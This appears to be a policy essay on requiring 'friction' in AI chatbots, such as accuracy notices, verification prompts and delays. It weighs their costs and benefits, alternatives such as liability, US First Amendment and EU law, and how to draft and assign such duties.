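Errors also remain common in medical advice. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice for patients* found that 11% of 276 chatbot answers about managing diabetes medication while fasting were unsafe or conflicted with the clinical guideline. Using 11% as the error rate in the first case would raise the gain to about $3.06 per showing. *Safety, accuracy, empathic communication, information quality, and readability* found that the share of unsafe answers about a painful bladder condition ranged from 5.2% for ChatGPT to 8.6% for DeepSeek and Doubao, though the differences between chatbots were not significant.

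Parts of a single reply can have very different error rates. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that between 18.2% and 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were invented, depending on the questions. OpenAI has since released newer models, but for those answers, a warning about the references would have been much more useful than one about the whole answer.

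The harm from rejecting a correct answer depends on where people turn instead. *But it sounded confident* notes that both misplaced scepticism and misplaced trust can harm patients. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* tested older models on questions about weight-loss surgery and found that 5.36% of the chatbots' answers were incorrect, compared with 17.34% of the experts'. Friction that sent patients with these questions from the chatbots to the experts could have left them worse informed.

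### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts time spent thinking only as a loss. For a student practising algebra, that time may be the main benefit, even when the assistant's answer is right. People who stop practising may also become worse at spotting errors, so friction that looks wasteful today could prevent mistakes later. A regulator would need evidence of these benefits before counting them, since friction in classrooms hasn't reliably improved learning.

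Dependence on a companion chatbot doesn't fit the formula, because the harm doesn't come from a wrong answer. Bernstein (2026) argues in *From Bans to Recalls* that adolescents learn social skills partly through disagreement and embarrassment, which an always-reassuring companion removes. If she is right, the loss builds up over months and can't be measured for each message, so a regulator would have to compare groups of users over a long period instead of putting a value on each reminder.

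Friction can also leave some users worse off even when the average gain is positive. Suppose half the users in the first case are good at checking, so that friction stops 40% of the wrong answers they would have accepted, and the other half never catch any. The average gain is still $1.12, but the first group gains $2.72 per showing and the second loses 48 cents. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows mathematically how small differences in people's ability to check AI output can lead to very different behaviour. Workers who check well produce better results with AI, while others rationally delegate too much and produce worse ones. A prompt to check does little for people who check poorly unless it also makes checking easier.

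People also differ in how much they mind the interruption. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers, points out that research on friction has mostly neglected whom it burdens. Participants who valued speed resisted friction most strongly. One of them had pasted AI output word for word, which friction is meant to discourage.

The formula covers harm to other people only if L includes it. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant how much notice a tenant must get, and the answer is wrong. The tenant may lose a home while the landlord loses little. The landlord has little reason to count the tenant's loss when deciding whether to keep a verification prompt on, so a rule is easier to justify here than when users risk only their own money.

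### The objection from paternalism

Adults take small risks to save time every day, and many would accept an occasional wrong answer in return for a quick one. It isn't obvious why the state should overrule them. ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, makes a similar objection on behalf of parents in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). It argues that government time limits undermine parents' authority, and that a feature that harms one child may be valuable to another.

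Bernstein replies that the restrictions on companion chatbots that critics call bans are really product recalls, like those for unsafe cars or drugs. On this view, the law requires manufacturers to prove that their products are safe rather than managing people's lives. That is a reasonable answer for products that endanger children, but a weaker defence of friction for adults, because the user, not the manufacturer, has to wait.

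People can accept a risk only if they know about it, and users often can't tell which AI answers are wrong. This justifies showing a warning or prompt by default, but not forcing it on an adult who understands the risk and wants to switch it off, unless someone else would bear the loss. Letting people choose means accepting that some will switch it off and regret it.

### Alternatives to a mandate

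Liability would make providers pay for harm and leave them to decide how to prevent it. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law from three American advocacy groups, would make a provider liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider had taken all reasonable care. In July, one of the three groups, EPIC (2026), welcomed a federal bill based on the model law. Liability adapts well to better models, because a provider whose model makes fewer mistakes pays less and can remove friction it no longer needs.

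But few people would sue over a $200 loss. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) note in *Mapping AI Policy* that victims bear the loss first and then face a legal process that may be slow, expensive and uncertain. Liability also makes the provider pay for L but not for c or G. Because the firm owes nothing when its warnings waste people's time or scare them away from right answers, it has an incentive to add too many. The model law's liability clause covers injuries to users, so the landlord's tenant would have to rely on other law.

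A duty of care is less strict. *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (Nonnecke, 2026) calls for companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to children. ITIF objects that such duties are vague and that firms would respond by restricting useful information about subjects such as mental health.

Published error rates would take no time from users. Winters and colleagues would require providers to assess risks and publish information about their chatbots every month. The state's attorney general would decide what that information must include. Lijo tested how much an accurate error rate matters by having an AI reviewer check AI drafts. When he told the reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. People may respond differently, but the result suggests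 that an outdated or understated error rate could be worse than none. Providers would also need to publish rates for each kind of task, because an average for physics would hide the difference in error rates between calculations and whole research projects.

Training a model to admit when it doesn't know tackles the problem before the user sees the answer. The model gives fewer wrong answers, and it doesn't interrupt people when it does know. Even instructions can help, as they did with Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first chatbot. Regulators can't easily judge a company's training methods, but they can test the finished model. Candour doesn't help with errors that the model makes confidently.

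Banning a specific feature works when the feature itself causes the harm. Colorado's HB 1263, for example, prohibits chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep people engaged. Unlike a reminder, such a ban takes no time from users and doesn't lose its effect through repetition. ITIF would rather have parents control these rewards, although it accepts that some of them exploit children's inability to recognise manipulation. A similar ban couldn't remove wrong answers, because the feature that produces them also produces the right ones.

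User-chosen settings are the least intrusive option. ITIF wants parents to have easy-to-use tools for setting time limits or restricting flattery, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that parents already have controls at every level from the internet provider to the app. Nonnecke objects that parents shouldn't have to anticipate every way a chatbot might harm their child. Bernstein adds that children routinely get around parental controls and companies have little incentive to enforce them. Settings best suit adults whose choices affect only themselves.

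A friction mandate could address harms that these alternatives miss. Wrong medication advice often causes losses too small for a lawsuit, the patient may not notice the error, and regulators have no separate feature to ban. Requiring assistants to prompt users to check an answer is most defensible in such cases, provided the prompt appears on the answers most likely to be wrong.

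## Checking whether the law allows the requirement

In the United States, a friction mandate must comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Among the possible requirements, a short, true notice about the company's own product is the most likely to be upheld, and a mandatory counter-argument is the least likely. European law allows compulsory warnings more readily, but it gives national governments little freedom to write their own rules for AI products.

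### When the government can make a company speak

Compelled speech is a message that the state forces someone to deliver. Courts use three main tests for it, and the choice of test often decides the case.

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add this. Under *Zauderer*, a state can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to a purpose such as preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2025) quotes another court's definition, under which a statement is "uncontroversial"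 if nobody disputes its truth in good faith and it isn't central to a live political or moral debate.

Other rules on commercial speech, which is mainly advertising, face a stricter test from *Central Hudson* (1980). The government must have a substantial interest, and the rule must directly advance it without going further than necessary. If the compelled message isn't commercial, courts generally apply strict scrutiny, which few laws pass. The government must then have a compelling interest and show that no less restrictive measure would serve it.

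*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the lenient test harder to use. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court found that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice described the state's services instead of the centres' own and abortion is a controversial subject. Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they were unlicensed. Although that notice was true and about the centres themselves, it probably failed too, because California had shown only a hypothetical harm and required the notice in as many as 13 languages, even in advertisements. The Court said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products, and a warning about AI errors would have to fit that exception.

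### Cigarette pictures and social-media warnings

Courts have disagreed about whether a frightening picture can be "purely factual". In 2012 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the first American picture warnings for cigarettes. The court thought the images were meant to provoke emotion, so it applied the *Central Hudson* test, and it found no adequate evidence that they would reduce smoking. Another appeals court upheld the underlying statute the same year. The Food and Drug Administration issued new pictures in 2020, and in 2024 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, upheld them under *Zauderer*, holding that a picture can be factual even if it upsets people. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, but in January 2025 a Texas judge postponed the warnings again on the separate ground that the agency had exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

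The social-media cases are closer to a friction mandate. Colorado's law required platforms to inform minors about the effects of social media on the brain and on health, using information supported by scientific research. Platforms could design their own method or use a pop-up that appeared after an hour's use in a day, or between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and repeated every half hour. Judge William Martínez blocked the law in November 2025, before it took effect.

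Colorado argued that the notices were factual and that the platforms' whole relationship with users was commercial. The judge looked instead at the compelled message, which was not an advertisement and concerned social media in general. The platforms had no economic reason to deliver it. In his view, the law made them give an opinion on a matter of social, political and scientific concern, so he applied strict scrutiny. He held that it made no difference that platforms could choose their own words, because they still had to speak.

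Eighteen attorneys general backed Colorado's appeal and defended the notices as "fact-based" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado*, 2026). Digital rights groups as well as industry opposed the law. The Center for Democracy & Technology and others argued that the message was "neither factual nor uncontroversial" (MediaPost, *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law*, 2026). The appeals court never ruled because Colorado dropped the appeal on 2 December 2026, according to *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026) from the Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief against the law.

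NetChoice, the technology trade group that won in Colorado, is also challenging similar laws elsewhere.

| State law | What platforms must show | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Health information for minors, by timed pop-up or another method | A judge blocked it in November 2025, and the state dropped its appeal in December 2026 |
| Minnesota | A warning that users must acknowledge | Took effect on 1 July 2026 without enforcement, and the parties were still arguing in August |
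| California, AB 56 | A timed health warning | NetChoice had sued by late October 2026 |
| New York, S4505 | A mental-health warning written by the state | NetChoice sued on 13 November 2026 |

MPR News (2026) found no labels on several sites when it checked on the morning Minnesota's law took effect. The California case could be the most useful to anyone drafting friction for a chatbot, because AB 56 combines words with a forced pause. After three hours' use, a minor must see a warning for 30 seconds and cannot skip it. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, describes New York's labels as making websites act as the state's mouthpieces.

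A judge did uphold a different New York notice requirement. Retailers that set a price using a customer's personal data must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, reproduces part of the ruling. The judge found the notice "necessarily accurate" because it applies only when a retailer has set a price this way, and he rejected the retailers' argument that it was literally true but misleading. The retailers appealed, and in February 2026 the privacy group EPIC (2026) filed a brief defending the law.

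The contrast between the price notice and Colorado's pop-up matters more for AI than the cigarette cases do. A company can check whether it used an algorithm to set a price, but it can't check in the same way whether social media harms a particular teenager, and researchers disagree about the general effect. Reminders that companion chatbots are not human appear on a timer, like Colorado's pop-up, but they resemble the price notice because they state a fact the company can check.

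### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech

No American appeals court has settled whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. The best-known ruling came in May 2025, in a lawsuit by Sewell Setzer's mother against Character.AI. Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage" (Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*). She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output. The law firm Mintz (2025) described the decision as a ruling that AI output is not protected, which goes further than the judge did.

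*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, by the free-speech group FIRE, objects that the judge gave the issue only a cursory analysis. The parties settled the case in January 2026, so no higher court will review her decision.

Later cases don't settle the question either. In 2026 a federal judge refused a request by Elon Musk's company xAI to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology. In the part of the decision quoted in Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*, the judge weighs the harm to each side, not whether the images are speech. Curl and Rozenshtein note that federal courts did block Hawaii's and California's laws on election deepfakes because the laws could discourage parody and satire, but those cases involved people using AI to express themselves.

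In August 2026 a federal judge declined to block a California law on addictive feeds, reasoning that a minor's personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). A state could try a similar argument about a chatbot that adapts to each user, but it would be harder to win because a developer shapes the content of an answer far more than a platform shapes the posts it ranks.

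This matters a great deal for a rule about what the answer itself must contain, but little for a fixed notice, whose words come from the company and not the model.

### Four draft duties

The rankings below are predictions from these rulings, and a court could reasonably disagree with any of them.

| Draft duty | Test a court would probably apply | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that "outputs may be inaccurate" | *Zauderer*, if the court treats the notice as commercial | Best |
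| Ten-second delay before an answer | The test for rules on time, place and manner | Fair, if it applies to every answer |
| Confidence figure on each answer | *Zauderer* for a measured fact, strict scrutiny for an opinion | Poor as a general duty |
| Required counter-argument | Strict scrutiny, unless chatbot output isn't speech | Worst |

**The accuracy notice.** In a letter asking Governor Hochul to veto New York's A3411, the trade group CCIA (2026) objected on constitutional grounds that compulsory labels can be compelled speech, and that courts allow them only when the science is "absolute and incontrovertible", as with cigarettes. This overstates the law, since neither *Zauderer*, which concerned a lawyer's fees, nor the New York pricing case, which concerned an algorithm, depended on settled science. In any case, nobody seriously disputes that chatbots make mistakes, and OpenAI already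 tells its users so.

CCIA's practical objections are stronger. The bill penalised each "instance" without defining the term, so 20 questions in one session could count as one violation or 20. A voice-only assistant has no screen on which to "display" anything. CCIA also said that people stop noticing repeated warnings. Some of its complaints, such as the vagueness of "inappropriate", concerned wording that legislators later removed.

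Hochul's objection was narrower: she thought the bill might "present constitutional and pragmatic challenges" because it also covered artistic work, Campbell reports. She had signed the state's social-media warning law in December 2025, so she evidently doesn't think all compulsory warnings are unconstitutional. Her concern about art is reasonable. A notice that a short story may be inaccurate protects nobody from deception, so it is hard to justify even under *Zauderer*, and judges in the deepfake cases took the effect on satire seriously.

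The sponsor, Clyde Vanel, replied that he had made the wording flexible enough for different platforms. After the Colorado ruling, that flexibility is a weak defence. Limiting the duty to products that people use for information would help more. A judge could still follow the Colorado reasoning and find that a notice inside a chatbot is not commercial speech, because it isn't an advertisement. But unlike Colorado's message, the notice describes the company's own product.

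Under *Zauderer*, a court would require little proof that a notice changes what people do. If the court chose the stricter *Central Hudson* test, it would require substantial proof, so the experiments on fixed notices would help the companies.

A company required to put a confidence figure such as "80%" beside an answer has to judge its own statement. In 2024, an appeals court ruled against a California law that made online businesses report on risks to children, partly because the law forced them to give subjective opinions. The Colorado order relies on that ruling. Requiring a confidence figure on whether a tax is fair, or whether a user should leave her husband, would also force a company to give a subjective opinion.

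The figure could still mislead people on factual questions. If GPT-5.6-sol displayed the 98% confidence it typically stated in the audit, the notice would accurately report the model's output but overstate how often the model was right. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, blocked a cancer warning about the weedkiller glyphosate for a similar reason. The warning was literally true, but most regulators thought glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. A measured error rate for a particular kind of question would be much easier to defend because it is a test result.

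The counter-argument is that a duty to add the other side to an AI answer looks very similar to the Florida law in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). That law made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised, and the Supreme Court unanimously struck it down. Even if the state used paired questions to show that the AI duty was neutral, it would still dictate what the answer had to discuss.

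The state's best chance would be to persuade a court that chatbot output isn't speech. The company could then invoke its users' right to receive the answer, as Character.AI did, although adding an argument interferes with that right less than removing one. A duty to offer counter-arguments when a user asks for them should be legally safer, because the state would require a function and the user would decide when to hear the message.

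A required delay carries no message, so the objection to compelled speech doesn't apply. Brett Frischmann, a law professor at Villanova, and Susan Benesch of Harvard argue that rules requiring delays or obstacles in digital design can be content-neutral, like traditional rules on the time, place and manner of speech (Speculative Friction's *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*). For example, a city can limit a concert's volume regardless of what the band plays. A content-neutral rule of this kind must serve a significant public interest, burden no more speech than it needs to, and leave people other good ways to communicate, but it doesn't have to be the least restrictive option.

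A ten-second wait before every answer could meet those conditions, since it withholds nothing. But the burden adds up to about 20 hours a year for someone who asks 20 questions a day. A court would want evidence that the wait achieves something, and in the experiment with photographs of meals, even a 30-second wait did no better than a click. Frischmann himself compares friction to speed bumps, which cities put on some residential streets but not on highways, and says nobody is proposing it for every interaction.

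Friction is most useful where mistakes do the most harm, but a delay that applied only to medical or political answers would depend on their subject. Courts usually treat such a rule as content-based and apply strict scrutiny. A delay triggered by the model's own uncertainty, whatever the subject, would be easier to defend as content-neutral, though judges have little precedent on this. Requiring confirmation before an agent spends money or deletes files is legally safer than either delay, because the law would regulate an action rather than speech.

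Neutral-looking time rules can also fail in court. Virginia limited under-16s to an hour a day on each social-media service by default, and a federal judge blocked the law in February 2026, less than two months after it took effect. The ruling is preliminary (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). California's SB 1119 sets similar default limits for children who use companion chatbots, so it clearly risks the same challenge. But courts don't agree on protections for minors. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit revived an Ohio law that requires parental consent for under-16s to use social media, and found that NetChoice was not the right party to assert children's rights (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio's Social Media Limits for Minors*).

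### Whether federal law overrides the states

A state rule that satisfies the First Amendment can still be invalid if it conflicts with federal law (pre-emption). Berkeley, California, required phone shops to give customers a notice about radio-frequency exposure. An appeals court upheld the notice under *Zauderer* in 2019, but a trial judge struck it down in 2020 because it conflicted with federal regulation of phones.

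Congress has not passed a general law overriding state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of them, but the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify laws that make models alter truthful outputs or that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. The administration could classify a requirement to present counter-arguments as the first kind of law and a required accuracy notice as the second.

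An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and a federal lawsuit would still need a basis in the Constitution or a statute. The order called for draft legislation that would override state AI laws but keep child-safety protections in place. As of early December 2026, states can therefore still pass friction mandates, though a mandate limited to children is less likely to face a federal challenge than one covering every user of a general-purpose assistant.

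### Proportionality and national rules in the EU

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free expression and the freedom to run a business, but European judges are more willing than American ones to accept compulsory messages. Their main test is proportionality. A measure must be suitable for a legitimate aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose a burden out of proportion to the benefit. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice used this test to uphold picture and text warnings covering 65% of the front and back of cigarette packs.

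An accuracy notice would probably pass easily. A ten-second delay is more doubtful because a company could ask why a one-click confirmation wouldn't be enough. A duty to present counter-arguments would raise free-expression problems in Europe too, but a court there would weigh those problems against the benefit to users instead of starting from a strong presumption against the law.

The AI Act is the bigger difficulty for a national government. It sets common rules so that companies can sell the same AI system across the EU, and its first recital says that member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. If France required ChatGPT to show a confidence figure, OpenAI could argue that Article 50 already fixes what providers must tell users. It is less clear how far the Act blocks national rules on matters it barely mentions,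 such as breaks from a companion chatbot.

The Act does leave member states some room to set their own rules. Article 50 preserves national transparency duties for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work. France could therefore more easily require a hospital to tell patients how it uses an assistant than require the developer to redesign the product. Member states may also keep or adopt laws that better protect workers when their employers use AI.

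The EU's older e-commerce rules also limit what national regulators can require, because they give the country where an online service is based the main responsibility for regulating it. In a 2023 case that Google brought against Austria, the Court of Justice held that other countries cannot impose general duties on a whole category of such services. OpenAI serves European users through an Irish company, so a French or Austrian friction requirement might not bind it. A duty on providers would be much safer from legal challenge in EU legislation, such as the proposed Digital Fairness Act.

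## Writing the duty and building a product that meets it

A friction mandate can survive a court challenge and still be impossible to follow. New York's vetoed A3411 required a warning about errors but left firms to guess where it should appear, who was responsible for it and what counted as one violation. A better law would specify which risky situations require friction and make the company that controls what users see responsible for providing it. It would also let that company choose the type of friction, provided it tests the result.

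### What A3411 left open

Some of the business groups that opposed A3411 objected to wording that legislators had already removed. Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* explains that the original bill required a warning to "consistently apprise" users that outputs might be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate", and set a penalty of $25,000. The final version dropped "inappropriate" and "consistently apprise" and cut the penalty to $1,000. The Business Council's *S934-A (Gonzalez) / A3411-B (Vanel)*, a memo from New York's statewide business lobby, still objected to "inappropriate", as did CCIA.

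Most of the complaints hold up against the New York State Assembly's final text.

| Complaint | Final text | Does the complaint hold? |
|---|---|---|
| No risk threshold | Covers all generative AI, whatever the use | Yes |
| "Conspicuously" is undefined | Gives no definition, size or example | Yes |
| No answer for voice products | Covers systems that generate audio, but requires firms to "display" the notice | Yes |
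| Internal tools are covered | Does not limit the duty to consumer products | Yes |
| Unclear what one violation is | Counts each user separately "for each instance", without defining an instance | Yes |
| "Inappropriate" is vague | Does not contain the word | No |

Suppose an employer gave 500 staff an assistant for a day without the notice, and each person had two sessions and asked ten questions in total. The maximum penalty would be $500,000 if each user counted as an instance, $1 million if each session did and $5 million if each question did. The text doesn't specify who sets the penalty, and it includes no period for firms to correct a mistake.

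Legislators could easily have defined "conspicuously", because they had done so a year earlier in New York's law on algorithmic pricing. That law requires a disclosure in the same medium as the price, near it and at the same time, in wording that the average customer can easily see and understand. Requiring the same medium would also have solved part of the voice problem, since a spoken answer would need a spoken notice, but it would not have settled when to give the notice. American Fintech Council's *NY* (2026), a veto request from a trade group for financial technology firms and banks, asks whether a voice agent would have to give the warning at the start of a call, before each response or at some other point.

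The missing risk threshold is harder to fix. The American Fintech Council wants any future bill to focus on general-purpose systems and exempt internal, productivity and ordinary customer service tools that existing law already regulates. Its members would benefit from that exemption, and customer service tools can also make mistakes, such as a bank's chatbot misstating a fee. The Business Council recommends copying Colorado's 2024 AI law, which required no disclosure when it would be obvious to a reasonable person that they were dealing with AI. That exception makes sense for a notice that the assistant is not human, but not for a warning that it can make errors.

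The bill may also have been too narrow. The Business Council points out that the bill covered only "self-supervised" models, which learn by predicting parts of their training data. Developers usually train chatbots this way first and then refine them with other methods, such as human feedback, so a firm could have argued that its product fell outside the law.

### Three ways to write the same duty

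Suppose a legislature wants fewer people to act on wrong medicine doses. It could write a design standard, which prescribes the feature itself:

> When an assistant gives a dose of a medicine, the provider shall display the words "Check this dose against the label before taking it" directly above the dose, in type at least as large as the answer's. The provider shall place a link to the medicine's official label beside those words.

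An inspector could check this in an hour by asking about 20 medicines. But the wording would stay the same after users had stopped noticing it, and the rule would make little sense for a smart speaker. The rule could also stay in force after models became so accurate that the notice did more harm than good.

A performance standard prescribes a measured result and leaves the design to the firm:

> In a test approved by the regulator, adult users of the assistant shall accept no more than 40% of wrong medicine doses and at least 90% of right ones. The provider shall repeat the test every year and whenever it replaces the model.

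This wording would still work if the firm changed its interface, but the percentages would need revision as models improved. Checking compliance would also cost much more. Every year, a regulator would need a study of each product similar to the two experiments on medical questions described earlier, which recruited 192 and 404 people. No one yet knows what limit is achievable. In both experiments, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers whichever display they saw.

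A process duty requires the firm to assess, test and document, without fixing the feature or the result:

> Before releasing an assistant, and after each major change to it, the provider shall assess how often users are likely to act on wrong medicine doses, take reasonable measures to prevent this, and test whether the measures work. The provider shall record its assessment, measures and test results, and give the record to the regulator within 30 days of a request.

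An official with some technical help could probably review the record in a few days, though a tidy record doesn't prove that users are safer. The duty adapts well to new products because the firm has to repeat the work after each major change. Its weak point is the word "reasonable", which will mean little until the regulator or a court explains it.

A process duty is the best starting point for most friction in a general-purpose assistant, because the evidence does not yet support requiring a single feature or pass mark. A design standard suits an agent's request to make a payment, because the amount and recipient will matter however the technology changes. Regulators could add performance standards once several years of test results show what good products achieve.

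### Colorado's proposed rules

Colorado is trying a mixture of these approaches. Its chatbot law, HB 1263, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law did not require the attorney general to write detailed rules, but his office thought they would make firms' obligations clearer, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. In August 2026 the office proposed the rules in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which cover age checks, emotional dependence, crisis referrals and telling people that a chatbot is not human. They don't cover ordinary wrong answers, but a drafter can still borrow a good deal from them.

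The rule on notices for minors is mostly a design standard. On a screen, the notice that the chatbot is not human must stay visible throughout the conversation, without scrolling or clicking. It must be in the language of the conversation or the account, and in type at least as large as any other text on the interface. A product with a large heading would need a notice in equally large type, which could fill much of a phone screen. Requiring the notice to match the size of the chatbot's replies would be enough.

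Colorado's draft rules would require a voice product to play the notice louder than the conversation, at reasonable intervals and whenever the user asks whether it is human. To decide whether the intervals are reasonable, the Department of Law would consider whether the firm had tested users' understanding, whether the notice "supports safer decision-making" and whether the firm had made changes after testing. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), which explains the draft, describes the aim as providing clarity while leaving room for improvement based on such tests.

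Colorado's draft also addresses a gap that lets operators in New York and California restart the three-hour clock whenever a user returns. It treats an interaction as continuous "regardless of temporary pauses in activity", even across separate chats or chatbot characters. But it doesn't specify how long a temporary pause can last, so it is unclear whether six short visits in a day count as one interaction or six.

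For emotional dependence, the law requires "reasonable measures". Under the draft, the Department would consider, among other things, tests using realistic scenarios with minors, whether safeguards still work after a model update, and how promptly the firm fixes weaknesses. For sexual content, the law requires "technically feasible" measures. Wilson (2026) reports in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* that parents campaigning for a stronger law say such language leaves too much to the companies. The draft partly addresses this concern by having the Department ask whether other firms already use comparable safeguards, whether the operator had documented its tests and alternatives, and even whether it could have chosen not to release the product. But these are factors to weigh, and a firm still can't tell in advance how much testing is enough.

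Firms object more to the timetable. At a hearing on 26 October, business groups complained that they had little time to prepare and that the rules might conflict with existing laws (Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). The Department had revised the draft on 6 October but kept the January start, promising to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) replies that this promise doesn't bind future enforcement. He asks for at least 12 months after publication of the final rules, or a chance to correct violations before facing a penalty. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

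The Chamber has a point about time. A firm can add a line of text in a few weeks, but it can't build and test a reliable classifier that quickly. The August draft also shows how easily detailed rules go wrong. It requires the first annual report to cover all of 2027 but makes it due by 1 July of that year.

### Who should be responsible

Three companies may be involved in providing one answer: the developer that trained the model, the app maker that built the product, and the employer or other customer that gives people access. A3411 put the duty on "the owner, licensee or operator", so all three might have owed the same notice. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that companies licensing a chatbot may have limited visibility into its design and limited control over it. A clinic that licenses a chatbot could therefore be liable for a notice screen it can't change.

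The app maker should have the main duty, because it decides what users see. The developer should have to supply what the app maker can't produce alone, such as confidence figures, known error rates and warning of model changes. Customers should have to leave the friction in place unless the law lets them change it. Colorado's draft divides duties in a similar way for software that helps make decisions about jobs, housing or credit. Under that draft, a company that builds on another firm's system must obtain that firm's documentation and pass it on. A company such as OpenAI, which both trains the model and runs the app, would have both sets of duties.

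Internal tools need a narrower exemption than business groups want. Colorado's draft appears to exempt workforce tools that require a login, according to Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). That makes sense for an assistant that summarises meetings. But if a nurse checks a dose on a hospital's internal assistant, a wrong answer could lead the nurse to harm a patient. The exemption should therefore not cover answers that could injure someone outside the workforce.

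Customer service tools are easier to deal with. In a July letter to the attorney general, the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) asked Colorado to clarify its exemption for chatbots limited to a "narrow and discrete topic". The test in the August draft is whether the chatbot completes a bounded task, such as answering a billing question or scheduling an appointment. A friction mandate could use the same test and exempt specific tasks instead of whole industries. A pharmacy's chatbot could then book a vaccination without friction, but would need friction when recommending a dose.

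### When friction should appear

The law should require friction where the harm prevented is likely to outweigh the burden on users, and let the regulator maintain the list of situations that meet this test. The regulator could then add or remove a situation without waiting for new legislation. An initial list might contain medicine doses, legal deadlines, and payments or deletions by an agent. In the United States, triggers based on subject would face a greater First Amendment risk than those based on an agent's actions.

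The trigger for friction has to depend on the answer as well as the question. A parent may ask how to bring down a fever without mentioning medicine, and the assistant may reply with a dose. A rule that applied only when the user asked for a dose would not cover this exchange.

### Who can switch it off

Adults should be able to switch off friction that protects only themselves. The control should appear beside the prompt, and software updates should not reset the choice. A firm that kept asking people to switch the prompt back on would annoy them and might break rules against dark patterns.

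Because children need different treatment, a friction mandate could let only a parent change a minor's default settings, following California's new law on children's companion chatbots (summarised in Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*).

Deciding who can turn off friction is harder when it protects someone other than the user. A parent giving medicine to a child shouldn't be able to remove the prompt permanently with one tap. But a nurse who asks 30 dose questions in a shift would soon stop reading it, and a hospital usually has its own checks. The law could let the hospital switch the prompt off for trained staff if it records the decision and accepts responsibility for the replacement checks.

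### Voice, APIs and agents

Some laws avoid the voice problem by excluding voice products. California's SB 243 exempts voice-activated assistants and many customer service tools and video game chatbots, according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. That may be reasonable for a law about companionship, but a wrong dose is just as dangerous when someone hears it. A spoken prompt should come immediately before the information it concerns, and again only if the medicine or dose changes. Unlike Colorado's notice, it needn't be louder than the conversation, because extra volume could startle people or reveal a private medical question to others in the room.

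An API lets another company's software send requests to a model and receive its answers, so the model's developer has no screen to show users anything. The developer should attach a machine-readable label to the answer, such as "contains a dose; strength unknown". The app maker would then have to turn the label into a prompt that suits its product.

An agent should ask the user for approval before it acts. If it is ordering medicine, the request should state the drug, strength, quantity and price. Users could approve routine repeat orders in advance, but any change in the drug, strength or quantity, or more than a small change in price, should require a new approval.

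### Violations and review

A law could avoid A3411's uncertainty by treating one fault as one continuing violation, with a penalty for each day it lasts. New York's companion law already sets its maximum at $15,000 a day. At that rate, a firm whose prompt disappeared for two days because of a software error could owe up to $30,000, whether 500 or five million people used the product. The regulator would need higher maximums for large firms and for deliberate violations. A grace period should cover faults that a firm finds, reports and fixes promptly, since waiving the penalty for every firm's first violation would reward firms that waited to be caught.

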